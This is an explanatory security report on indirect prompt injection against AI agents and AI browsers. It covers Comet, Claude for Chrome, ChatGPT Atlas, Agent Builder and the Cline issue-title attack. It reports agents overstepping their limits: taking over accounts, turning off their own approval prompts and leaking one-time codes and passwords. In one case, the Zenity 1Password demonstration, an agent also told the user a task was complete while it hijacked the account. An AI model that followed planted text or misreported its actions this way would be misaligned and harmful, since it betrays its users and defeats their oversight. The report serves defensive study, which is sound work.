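# Hijacked logins, altered agent settings and excessive data exposure through indirect prompt injection

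## How an agent's access becomes an attacker's access

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a web browser, a mail program or a code runner, in a loop until it finishes a task. To be useful, it works with its user's logins and data. It also reads text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, incoming email, bug reports and shared documents. Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in such text and the agent follows them. The attacker can gain some of the user's access this way without logging in to anything or talking to the agent.

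Indirect prompt injection can lead to three threats. In authentication hijacking, an attacker gets an agent to use, leak or create a login on the attacker's behalf. In self-modification, planted text causes the agent to change its own settings, memory, instructions or tools. In excessive data exposure, the agent reads or releases more data than its task requires. These threats overlap, and a single email can set off all three.

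### One stream of text

In a hypothetical case, Marta runs a community choir and uses an agent that can search and send her email, change her mailbox settings, open the choir's shared folder and keep notes between sessions. A concert hall writes to her about room hire, and she asks the agent to summarise the message.

The software around the model first assembles a single text from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any notes from earlier sessions and Marta's request. The model continues that text with a call to the mail tool for the hall's message. The software runs the call with Marta's login and adds the email to the end of the text. The model then continues the longer text with another tool call or with the summary Marta wanted. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) similarly defines an agent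 as a system that takes in input, keeps state from one turn to the next, plans, and acts on the world through tools. Chu contrasts this with a plain model that takes one input and gives one output, where a filter at each end can cover the whole exchange.

Now suppose the sender added a few sentences in white type on a white background, addressed to any assistant that might read them. Marta can't see them, but they reach the model in the same form as her own request. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes everything as "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes. The model has learned to follow instructions, so it may follow the sender's as well as Marta's.

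Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats a user's entry as a command. Language models have no equivalent. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous for this reason. David C writes that inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'", and that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use the term "instruction boundary collapse" for a system's failure to keep instructions apart from content, which leads it to misread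 content as instructions.

Developers try to separate instructions from fetched text by labelling that text, training models to rank the user's wishes above anything in a document, and running detectors over incoming content. These measures can make attacks harder, and attack success rates (the share of attempts in which an agent obeys) vary with the model and its defences. But a label is only more text for the model to process, unlike a parameterised query, which the database enforces. An attacker who fails can also reword the message and send it again. Willison sharply criticises products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, calling that "very much a failing grade" in web security.

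### From typed attacks to planted ones

Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" in 2022, borrowing it from SQL injection. The early examples were mostly direct, meaning that the person chatting with a model typed the hostile instructions. In 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointing out that the person prompting the model need not be the attacker. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built around GPT-4. These products were far less capable than today's agents.

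Greshake and colleagues classified the ways planted text can reach a model. An attacker can put it on a web page or in a code repository for a search to retrieve, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it in themselves. A short injection can contain an instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and images can contain instructions too. The consequences they foresaw included an email assistant that reads private data and sends it out, and an injection that copies itself into an agent's memory and so persists into later sessions. They also noticed that an attacker might not have to script an attack in detail, because the model could work out some of the steps from a goal alone.

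The difference between direct and indirect injection matters most for access. If Marta types hostile instructions to her own assistant, she gains little because the mailbox is already hers. A stranger gains the use of her mailbox if the assistant obeys instructions in their email. Direct injection can gain an attacker more on a company's public chatbot, where the person typing has fewer rights than the system behind it. Willison complains that developers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which is persuading a model to produce something its maker forbids, and then dismiss both as merely embarrassing output.

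### A deputy with two masters

The underlying problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

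Hardy found no faulty line in the code, which had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. He wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", the user who ran it and the company that installed it. It had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a given write. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of its name. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

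Marta's assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. Her login works the same way whether she or the concert hall prompted the action. But an agent is harder to protect. The compiler's code fixed which job it was doing at each moment, such as statistics or debugging, so engineers could attach the right authority to each job. In an agent, the text it reads helps determine the next job. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. The same post repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the hall's email could get Marta's assistant to do only what the hall could already do itself.

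Chu's review of 116 papers, which runs to April 2026, traces every surveyed attack on the tool layer to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". In security, a principal is a party on whose authority a system acts. The phrase fits a system that gives an outsider's text the trust meant for its user. No second reader checked Chu's classification of the papers. The review also mostly leaves out industry reports, so the finding covers the academic literature better than it covers incidents.

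### Authentication hijacking

After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a session token, a string that stands in for the password until the session ends. In ordinary session hijacking, an attacker steals or predicts a valid token and uses it to get in, as defined in *Session hijacking attack* by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. Injected text also gives an attacker other routes, which differ in how long the access lasts.

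*Acting inside a live session* requires no theft, because the assistant is already logged in as Marta. The hidden sentences could make it cancel the choir's booking at a rival hall. The attacker's influence lasts only while the assistant is following the hidden sentences, but the booking stays cancelled.

*Leaking a credential* means passing on a secret that proves identity, such as a password, a token or a one-time code. Marta's mailbox holds login codes and password-reset links. If the assistant sends one to the attacker, the attacker can log in from another computer without using the assistant again, until the secret expires or Marta revokes it. Researchers extracted a one-time code this way in a demonstration against Comet, an AI browser.

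*Creating new access* lets an attacker keep reaching data after the initial attack. The assistant might add a rule that forwards copies of Marta's future mail, or share the choir's folder with an outside account. Changing her password would not remove the forwarding rule.

Acting inside a user's session through an agent closely resembles an older attack, cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page or email causes the victim's browser to send a request to a site where the victim is logged in. OWASP's *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* explains that browsers attach the user's credentials to such requests automatically, so the site cannot distinguish a forged request from a real one. A session identifier shows who is logged in, but not whether that person meant to send the request. An agent's tools usually don't check this either.

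Agents make request forgery worse in three ways. The response to a forged request normally goes to the victim's browser, where the attacker cannot see it. OWASP notes that these attacks therefore aim to change something, such as an email address or a bank balance. An agent can read the response and pass it on. A forger also has to predict every step of a transaction beforehand, whereas an agent can look at each page and work out what to click next. Finally, the standard defence is for the site to put a secret value in each genuine form, which a forged request lacks. An agent opens the genuine form and submits it with the secret value in place, so this defence does not stop it.

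### Self-modification

An agent can often change the things that determine its behaviour, including its settings. For example, a setting may control whether the assistant must show Marta an approval prompt, a request to confirm, before it sends mail. If hidden text gets the assistant to turn that prompt off, the assistant can then send mail without her approval. A safety setting that the assistant can edit protects Marta only as long as nobody persuades the assistant to change it.

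*Memory* is the store of notes that an agent carries between sessions. The email might lead the assistant to record that the concert hall handles all of the choir's bookings and should receive a copy of every schedule. When Marta asks for help with the spring programme weeks later, the software loads the note along with everything else, and the assistant acts on it, though the email itself may be gone. Chu points out that there may be no detectable anomaly on either the day of the injection or the day of the harm, and found no test suite in the surveyed papers that measures attacks spanning multiple sessions. Figures for how often agents resist injection are therefore weak evidence of how well they resist attacks through memory.

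Attackers can also change an agent's instructions through its *tools*. Many agents connect to outside services through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each tool comes with a written description, which the model reads to know when to use it, so a description can carry planted instructions just as an email can. An injection might get an agent to connect to a new tool, or whoever runs a connected tool might alter its description afterwards. Strictly speaking, the agent has not changed itself in the second case, but either way Marta's assistant now works from instructions she never agreed to.

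### Excessive data exposure

The assistant needs to read only one email to summarise it. If the hidden text makes it also search the mailbox for choir members' phone numbers and medical notes, it has read too much. If it then includes what it found in a reply to the hall, it has leaked the data. A narrower scope, meaning the set of data and actions that a login permits, limits what the assistant can read, and restricting where it can send data helps prevent leaks. Excessive reading can also happen without an attacker, through a vague request or an overly broad search, and it does less damage if the data isn't sent anywhere.

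The term "excessive data exposure" comes from OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical API Security Risks* (2019), where it is the third entry. APIs are the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The fault arises when a server returns everything it holds about an item and relies on the app to show only the proper part. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a mobile app requests the details of a comment on an article, and the server's reply includes sensitive data about the comment's author. Anyone who watches the traffic can read it. OWASP warned that automatic tools usually miss the fault, because telling legitimate data from excess requires a deep understanding of the application.

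When an agent connects to such a server, the agent is the client app. The client-side filtering that OWASP already considered unsafe is then done by a language model, which can follow instructions written by outsiders.

In the 2023 edition, OWASP merged the entry with Mass Assignment, a fault in which a server lets a client change properties of a record that the client should not be able to change. According to the release notes, quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, the root cause of both was a failure to check authorisation for each property of an object, rather than for the object as a whole. A similar failure can be seen in agents. The assistant could read Marta's medical notes because it had permission for a whole mailbox, and it could switch off her approval prompt because it had permission for a whole settings file. In both cases, nothing checked whether the task justified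 access to that particular part.

### OWASP's list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP issued a separate list for agents. Its launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), introduced ten categories, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Authentication hijacking belongs mainly to ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises that category as agents that "unintentionally reuse, escalate, or leak inherited credentials or access", which clearly covers live sessions and leaked secrets, and slightly less clearly covers newly created access. Planted memories come under ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, and altered tools under ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. No category is named for changed settings. The nearest is probably ASI02, Tool Misuse, since the agent makes the change with a tool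 it legitimately has. Data leaks also fall under ASI02, or under ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, where the launch post gives the example of an office assistant that hidden prompts turned into a channel for stolen data.

These categories mix causes with effects, so one incident can fit several. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give an attack on the MCP server of GitHub, the code-hosting site, as their example of a supply-chain fault, while Willison uses the same attack to illustrate data theft. A category number is useful for filing a case, but the permission the agent used and the check that was missing explain more about what went wrong. The launch post also describes the risks as "not theoretical", which is partly fair, but some of its examples, including the office assistant and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini, were researchers' demonstrations, not thefts from real victims.

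### The lethal trifecta

Willison's quicker test is whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", is open to data theft. Loading an image or giving the user a link to click is enough to communicate with the outside, because the web address itself can contain the stolen data. Marta's assistant meets all three conditions through her mailbox alone. The mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the assistant can send from it.

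The test has a good record. Willison lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others, plus three more from the weeks before the essay appeared in June 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the specific route through which data could leave. That stops the leak, but the model remains just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions. It also doesn't protect people who combine their own tools through MCP, because no single vendor sees the whole combination. Willison was still adding cases in 2026, with thirty posts under the tag.

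The trifecta describes excessive data exposure almost exactly. It also covers leaked credentials, since passwords and reset links are private data. In one of Willison's examples, an email asks an assistant to forward password-reset messages to the sender and then delete them. The sender can then use the leaked messages to take over the account.

Willison's test covers only part of authentication hijacking. To cancel Marta's booking or share her folder with an outsider, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted text and can change something. The agent doesn't have to send private data anywhere. Self-modification likewise needs only untrusted text and a setting, memory or tool list that the agent can write to. It can also add a capability that the agent lacked. An assistant with no way to send data out passes Willison's test, but if hidden text can make it connect to a new tool, it may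 then fail. Memory causes a similar problem, because the untrusted text can arrive in one session and the private data in another, and neither session looks dangerous on its own.

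## An AI browser that gave away its user's account

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can read the page on screen, open other pages, and click and type in them. Because the assistant works inside the user's own browser, it can act on any site where the user is logged in. In July 2025 Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the rival browser maker Brave, found that a third party's comment on a public forum could make the assistant hand over its user's Perplexity account. That August, Chaikin and Sahib described the attack, a research demonstration of indirect prompt injection, in *Agentic Browser Security*.

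### From a summary to a stolen account

In the demonstration, a user opens a Reddit post and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page. One comment contains instructions for the assistant behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. Comet passes part of the page to its model without separating the user's request from the strangers' comments. The model then follows the instructions in the comment:

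1. It opens the user's account page at Perplexity and reads the email address.
2. It starts a new login with that address, and Perplexity emails a one-time code. Because the user is already logged in, the comment directs the assistant to a variant of Perplexity's web address that the browser treats as a separate site.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is also logged in, and reads the code.
4. It posts the email address and the code as a reply to the comment.

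The attacker reads the reply and logs in as the user, who has done nothing since clicking the summary button.

The assistant used the user's logged-in sessions to look up the address at Perplexity, read the code in Gmail and post on Reddit. It didn't need a session to request the code, since anyone who knows an email address can do that. The assistant's Reddit reply exposed a credential that anyone else reading the thread could also have used.

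The attacker didn't have to run a website or contact the user. Comet had permission to browse as the user, but it didn't check whether each action served the user's request. Summarising a Reddit page doesn't require opening a mailbox or posting a reply, but Comet did both without asking the user to confirm.

### Why the same-origin policy did not help

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which normally lets a script on a web page read data only from its own origin, meaning the same protocol, domain name and port. A script on Reddit can't read an open Gmail tab. It can make the browser send a request to Gmail, but the browser withholds the response unless Gmail allows Reddit to see it. Without this policy, any page could read the bank balance of a visitor who was logged in to their bank.

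The Reddit comment contained no script. The assistant opened Gmail as a person would, and Gmail showed the inbox because the browser was logged in. The assistant then typed the code into a reply on Reddit. The browser had nothing to block because the code passed between the sites through the model, without any script from Reddit reading data from Gmail.

People do much the same when they copy a booking reference from an email into an airline's website. The same-origin policy doesn't restrict them, because they are entitled to see both sites and they decide what to copy. Comet's assistant had the same freedom, but a stranger controlled what it copied by posting a comment. Chaikin and Sahib call the policy "effectively useless" against such an attack, although it still stops ordinary hostile scripts. Applying it to the assistant would protect users, but would also prevent much of what they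 want from an agent, such as copying details from an emailed invitation into a calendar on another site.

### Why the one-time code did not help

Many sites email a login code as a second factor, on top of a password. The code shows that whoever is logging in can read a particular mailbox, so a thief who has guessed or bought the password still can't get in without access to that mailbox. This protection fails if the same attacker can get both the password and access to the mailbox.

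An attacker who controls an agent in a logged-in browser can often get past both the password and the emailed code, because the browser may fill in a saved password on the login page and the agent can open the inbox where the code arrives. In the Comet demonstration, access to the inbox was enough, because Perplexity's login asked only for the email address and the code.

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes a later attack that the security company Zenity demonstrated against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The attacker starts a login or password reset at Slack or X, and the agent watches the victim's Gmail for the verification code and passes it to the attacker, so the agent doesn't have to visit the login page.

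A code from an app on a separate phone would be harder to steal this way, since the agent can't normally read the phone. A physical security key would be better still, because it produces no code for an agent to pass on. But both protect only the login, so an agent could still misuse a session that is already open.

### Perplexity's fixes

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete on 28 July. Brave's tests on 13 August suggested that a further fix had worked, and Brave published the attack a week later. It then tested again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and reported it again.

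According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications said that the company had worked with Brave to repair the vulnerability and that it "is fixed." It isn't clear whether that statement came before or after Brave's update. Both companies could also have been right, since a vendor can block one version of an attack and leave the model open to a reworded one. Brave's account contains no evidence that anyone used the flaw against real users.

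Brave had a commercial interest in the finding, since it makes a competing browser and examined Comet for comparison while building its own browsing agent, Leo. That is a reason to read its account with some care, but Perplexity accepted the report and changed its product in response. Brave didn't have a complete solution for its own agent either. It recommended that browsers separate the user's instructions from web page content. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Agentic Browser Security*, replied that nobody had yet shown a convincing way to do this, and suspected that no agentic browser extension could be built safely.

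More attacks followed within two months. In October 2025 Brave showed that Comet would follow instructions written in barely visible text inside a screenshot. Another browser, Fellou, would follow instructions on a hostile page when a user asked its assistant to visit that page. The security company LayerX found that a crafted link could make Comet send out emails and calendar data, but Perplexity reportedly saw "no security impact" in the finding. On 22 October Perplexity's security team wrote that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry", according to PPC Land.

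### PleaseFix and the password manager

On 3 March 2026, Zenity (2026) announced a family of attacks on browser agents called PleaseFix, named after ClickFix, a scam in which attackers trick people into carrying out harmful actions themselves. Two demonstrations against Comet began with a calendar invitation that contained hidden instructions. When the user asked Comet to deal with the invitation, it followed those instructions. In one demonstration, it read files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker. In the other, it broke into the user's password manager, 1Password.

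According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, 1Password's defences didn't stop this because Comet was running on a device where the user had already signed in. Signing in on a new device requires both a password and a Secret Key, a code created on the user's own device that 1Password cannot recover. In the setup Zenity tested, 1Password's browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the browser in to the 1Password website. Comet could then open a saved login, reveal the password and send it to the attacker inside a web address.

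Zenity also took over the whole 1Password account. Comet changed the account password to one the attacker had chosen, then collected the Secret Key and sent that out too. Meanwhile, it told the user that the calendar task was complete.

If the user had set up an additional login factor, the attacker could not have signed in with the new password and the Secret Key, according to Zenity Labs. This would have prevented the takeover but not the theft of individual passwords, because Comet read those ina session that was already open. That theft is serious because one open password manager session can give access to dozens of other accounts.

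Zenity reported the 1Password attack to Perplexity and 1Password in November 2025, and Perplexity fixed the browser side before publication. It improved its detection of injected text, made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation, and let customers bar the agent from chosen sites. 1Password treated the problem as a general risk of AI browsing rather than a flaw in its own product. It added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in a password. Zenity Labs says using both settings would have prevented the attack, but users have to switch them on. Someone who installs both products and keeps the default settings still has a long unlock period and automatic sign-in.

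The fix for file access was less durable. Zenity got around it twice, as Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports.

### The same problem in other browsers

In August 2026, Zenity demonstrated PleaseFix attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference: Comet, Claude for Chrome, Google's Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. In the attack on Claude for Chrome, the user asked for a summary of recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. The agent sent the inbox to the attacker and shared every file in the user's Google Drive with an outside account.

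The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting, according to Notebookcheck. This may be because, by SecurityWeek's account, Claude loaded harmless-looking software, which then ran the attacker's code. An approval prompt protects a user only if it makes clear what the action will do.

Atlas had a safeguard against unwanted purchases, but it failed. A planted comment on X led the agent to Amazon, where it filled a cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had blocked Atlas from clicking the final purchase button but not from buying by other means, so Atlas asked Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order. In a second demonstration, Atlas sent phishing messages to everyone in the victim's WhatsApp contacts. Neither attack required stolen credentials. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* credits OpenAI with taking security seriously when it built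 the browser.

According to Notebookcheck, some vendors issued patches, while others described the behaviour as intended. Anthropic received Zenity's findings in December 2025 and January 2026 and classed them as "informative". OpenAI acknowledged its report in January. Neither company had patched the reported issues when SecurityWeek covered them in August.

By then, OpenAI had added safeguards against data leaking through the web addresses an agent opens, as its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes. The passwords left 1Password this way. The safeguards wouldn't stop an agent from sending WhatsApp messages or filling a shopping cart. OpenAI had also scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August 2026. This was a product decision, not a security fix, since the company moved the browsing agent into a new desktop app, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT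 Atlas browser* (2026) reports.

*PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), a conference abstract by Zenity's co-founder, argues that browser makers rely mainly on training the model to behave safely, while their design choices remove older protections. Zenity sells security products for agents, so it gains from alarm about them. But OpenAI has taken a similar position, saying in December 2025 that some attacks on AI browsers were probably here to stay (Fortune, 2025). LayerX later showed how training can fail. In mid-2026 it got AI browsers to leak passwords by leading them to treat the situation as if it were not real (The Next Web, *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*).

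### Hijacks that need no planted text

An attacker can also take over an agent's access without giving the model anything to read. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Manifold Security had found such a flaw in Claude for Chrome. When a user clicks a certain button on Anthropic's website, the extension opens with one of nine ready-made tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check. Another extension with permission to run scripts on Anthropic's website could therefore forge the click and start a task.

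The attacker needs a rogue extension in the victim's browser and can choose a task but not write one. By default, the user also has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", Claude starts immediately. Manifold demonstrated the forged click but did not go on to steal any mail. It rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 with the approval prompt on and 9.6 with it off.

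Manifold classified the flaw as indirect prompt injection, but the label fits badly because Anthropic wrote all nine prompts, so a model that ignored every planted instruction would still carry out the task. The flaw is also much easier to fix than injection, because one added line of code would reject forged clicks. Anthropic had already restricted what other extensions could send to Claude in May, after LayerX showed that one could send it any text. It closed Manifold's report as part of that earlier problem, and as of 14 July it had not released a patch for the forged clicks. Two months later, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that rogue extensions could also manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

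*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's shared conversations that did not involve the model's judgement. ChatGPT can display small web pages that run code, and it keeps them on a separate origin so that they can't read the user's account. The same-origin policy worked as intended, but a mathematics component on the main page accepted messages from any origin and inserted their contents into the page. Researchers at Parameter used this component to run their own code as if it belonged to ChatGPT's website. Opening their shared link while signed in exposed a user's private conversations and gave the researchers control of the account.

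OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October 2026 and paid a $5,000 reward. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) considers that a bit cheap for something so serious. OpenAI could fix the flaw because Parameter had found a gap in a barrier that otherwise worked. The Comet attack left no comparable gap to close, because moving between sites is part of the assistant's job.

### A link that built an agent

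The ChatGPT Agent Builder flaw, which became public in July 2026, falls between these types. Agent Builder lets people create agents that work with their email, files and chat accounts, and run on a schedule. Zenity Labs found that a link to the builder could contain a prompt, which the page submitted automatically when a logged-in user opened the link. The attacker wrote the prompt, but it reached the model as the user's own request rather than through a document or web page. Even a model that could perfectly separate its user's words from everyone else's would therefore have followed it. This makes the attack a form of cross-site request forgery.

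In Zenity's demonstration, one click created an agent that reused the victim's existing account connections, so the victim didn't have to approve any new ones. The builder turned off the approval prompt for Outlook, published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked the victim's inbox for new instructions from the attacker and emailed back the results.

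The builder should have required the user's confirmation before acting on a prompt from a link, and it should not have let a prompt switch off the approvals meant to restrain the agent. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later.

### The September 2026 ChatGPT flaw

Ofonagoro (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session*, covers a September finding by the security company Check Point. The attack depended on injection, although the headline could suggest an ordinary stolen login. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that the attacker first had to get the victim's ChatGPT to read a planted prompt or a shared conversation. This text directed the agent to look for further instructions in a place that both the attacker's and the victim's accounts could reach.

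That place was an internal store of software packages. ChatGPT runs code for each account in a separate container, an isolated environment that can't contact other accounts' containers. But every container could use the package store and attach notes to its items, and other containers could read those notes. Check Point used the notes to pass instructions to the victim's agent and send stolen data back. In its demonstration, ChatGPT fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session while answering an ordinary question.

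ChatGPT used a Gmail connection that the victim had authorised, rather than a stolen session token. Comet had similarly used an open inbox a year earlier. OpenAI has since closed the route through the package store.

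## Real attacks: the stolen Cline publishing token and injections found on the web

The attacks on Comet and ChatGPT were researchers' demonstrations, but in February 2026 an attacker used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had explained in *Clinejection* (2026) how an outsider could steal such a token by opening a bug report with hostile instructions in its title.

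### An agent that read every bug report

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, such as a bug report. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new issue and write a first response. It started automatically no matter who opened the issue, and it could run commands on its host machine. The software copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt.

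Khan tested the flaw on a copy of the project, using his own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions in his title and ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made.

An attacker who controlled the agent could reach Cline's publishing tokens through another automated job, even though the agent's own access was limited. The agent could read Cline's code but not change it, and it could write to issues. The only secret directly within its reach was a key for Anthropic's service. But GitHub lets a project's automated jobs share a cache, a store of files that one job saves so that later jobs run faster. The job that built and published a test version of Cline every night held the publishing tokens and reused files from this cache. An attacker could use the agent to leave altered files there for the nightly job to run.

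Cline had restricted what the agent could do on GitHub, but nothing checked whether the nightly job loaded files from a trustworthy source. In its *Post-mortem*, Cline writes that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" (the ability to run commands). According to The Hacker News, the flaw builds on PromptPwnd, a pattern of misconfigured agents that Aikido Security had already made public.

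### Why test-release tokens could publish the real product

Cline's tokens for publishing test versions could also publish the main product. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two registries where programmers get extensions for their code editors, tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its test and main extensions under the same identity. npm, a registry for JavaScript software, can tie a token to a single package, but Cline used one package for both the test and main versions of its command-line tool.

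Khan recommended publishing test versions under a separate name, from a separate account. Without that separation, anyone who stole the nightly tokens could have sent a malicious update to every user of the editor extension. Many editors install updates automatically, and an extension runs with all of the user's permissions, often on a computer that holds passwords, access keys and private source code.

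### Five weeks without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and sent another email on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent and began replacing its credentials within 30 minutes.

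Someone may have got in before then. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly job failed several times in an unusual way. Khan recognised the traces of Cacheract, a cache-tampering tool he had released himself. On 10 February he received an anonymous email from someone claiming to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens and that users didn't need to do anything.

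Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. It had checked its work on an npm management page, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool.

The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script, which installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, detected the release 14 minutes after publication, according to a report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline took almost eight hours to publish a clean version and revoke the right token. It found no malicious code in the release and no sign that anyone had taken users' data. The editor extensions were unaffected because Cline had replaced their tokens on 9 February.

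A blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000, which is close to normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads over 30 days, or about 4,650 every eight hours. The number of downloads isn't the number of compromised developer machines, because automated systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly.

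Plate, writing for the security company Endor Labs, considers the impact low and says the attack has "more the character of a prank than a serious attack". That is a fair assessment of the damage, since OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish a version that stole passwords, and users would have installed it just as readily.

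### How the thief probably got in

Cline confirms that an unauthorised party used a compromised token to publish the release. It is less certain that the thief got the token through the agent. Khan writes that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw. He also says it is unclear whether the earlier tampering began with the agent, though that was "the most obvious path". Cline explains how an attacker could have used the agent to reach the token, but doesn't say that the thief did so.

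Other accounts state as fact that an unknown actor exploited the flaw, including Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and the blog post that LWN quotes. The AI Incident Database qualifies the claim with "reportedly".

Khan's inference is reasonable. The traces in the nightly job match the second half of the route he described, and they date from a period when anyone with a GitHub account could have attempted the first half. The sender of the anonymous email also claimed to have an npm credential a week before someone used one. But the traces are evidence only that someone probably tampered with the cache, which an attacker could have reached by other means. The case is therefore firm evidence of a stolen publishing credential, and good but incomplete evidence of a real indirect prompt injection.

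### Stored tokens and short-lived credentials

A stored publishing token is a secret that a project saves for its release jobs. The registry accepts it from anyone who has a copy, on any computer, until it expires or someone revokes it. This made Cline's mistake serious, because the token still worked eight days after the company thought it had revoked it.

npm also offers trusted publishing, which needs no stored secret. The maintainers tell npm in advance which automated job may publish the package. When that job runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. npm checks the statement and lets the job publish for a short time. A thief who copied the credential would have to use it almost immediately. The published version can also carry a provenance attestation, a signed record of the source code and the job that produced it.

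Cline had already set up trusted publishing, but according to Plate it had apparently left the older method enabled. npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting the older method once trusted publishing works. The unauthorised release stood out because it came from an ordinary account and had no attestation, a change that StepSecurity calls a strong sign of a compromised release. npm still accepted the release, and few users check for attestations by hand. A typical project also depends on hundreds of packages, so Plate argues that package managers should be able to refuse versions without attestations.

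Short-lived credentials would have made the stolen token useless, but an attacker whose code runs inside the release job could still obtain a fresh credential there and publish at once. Cline therefore also stopped its release jobs from using the shared cache. It now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials and tests that revoked credentials have stopped working. It has also said that any future agent of this kind will have read access but won't be able to run commands.

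### Injections on public web pages

The Cline attack is a single case, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are. Researchers have looked for others by searching the web for text addressed to AI agents.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers first searched for well-known injection phrases, but most of the matches were false alarms because many of the pages were articles about prompt injection. They then had the Gemini model judge the purpose of each match and whether it was out of place on the page, and finally checked the results by hand.

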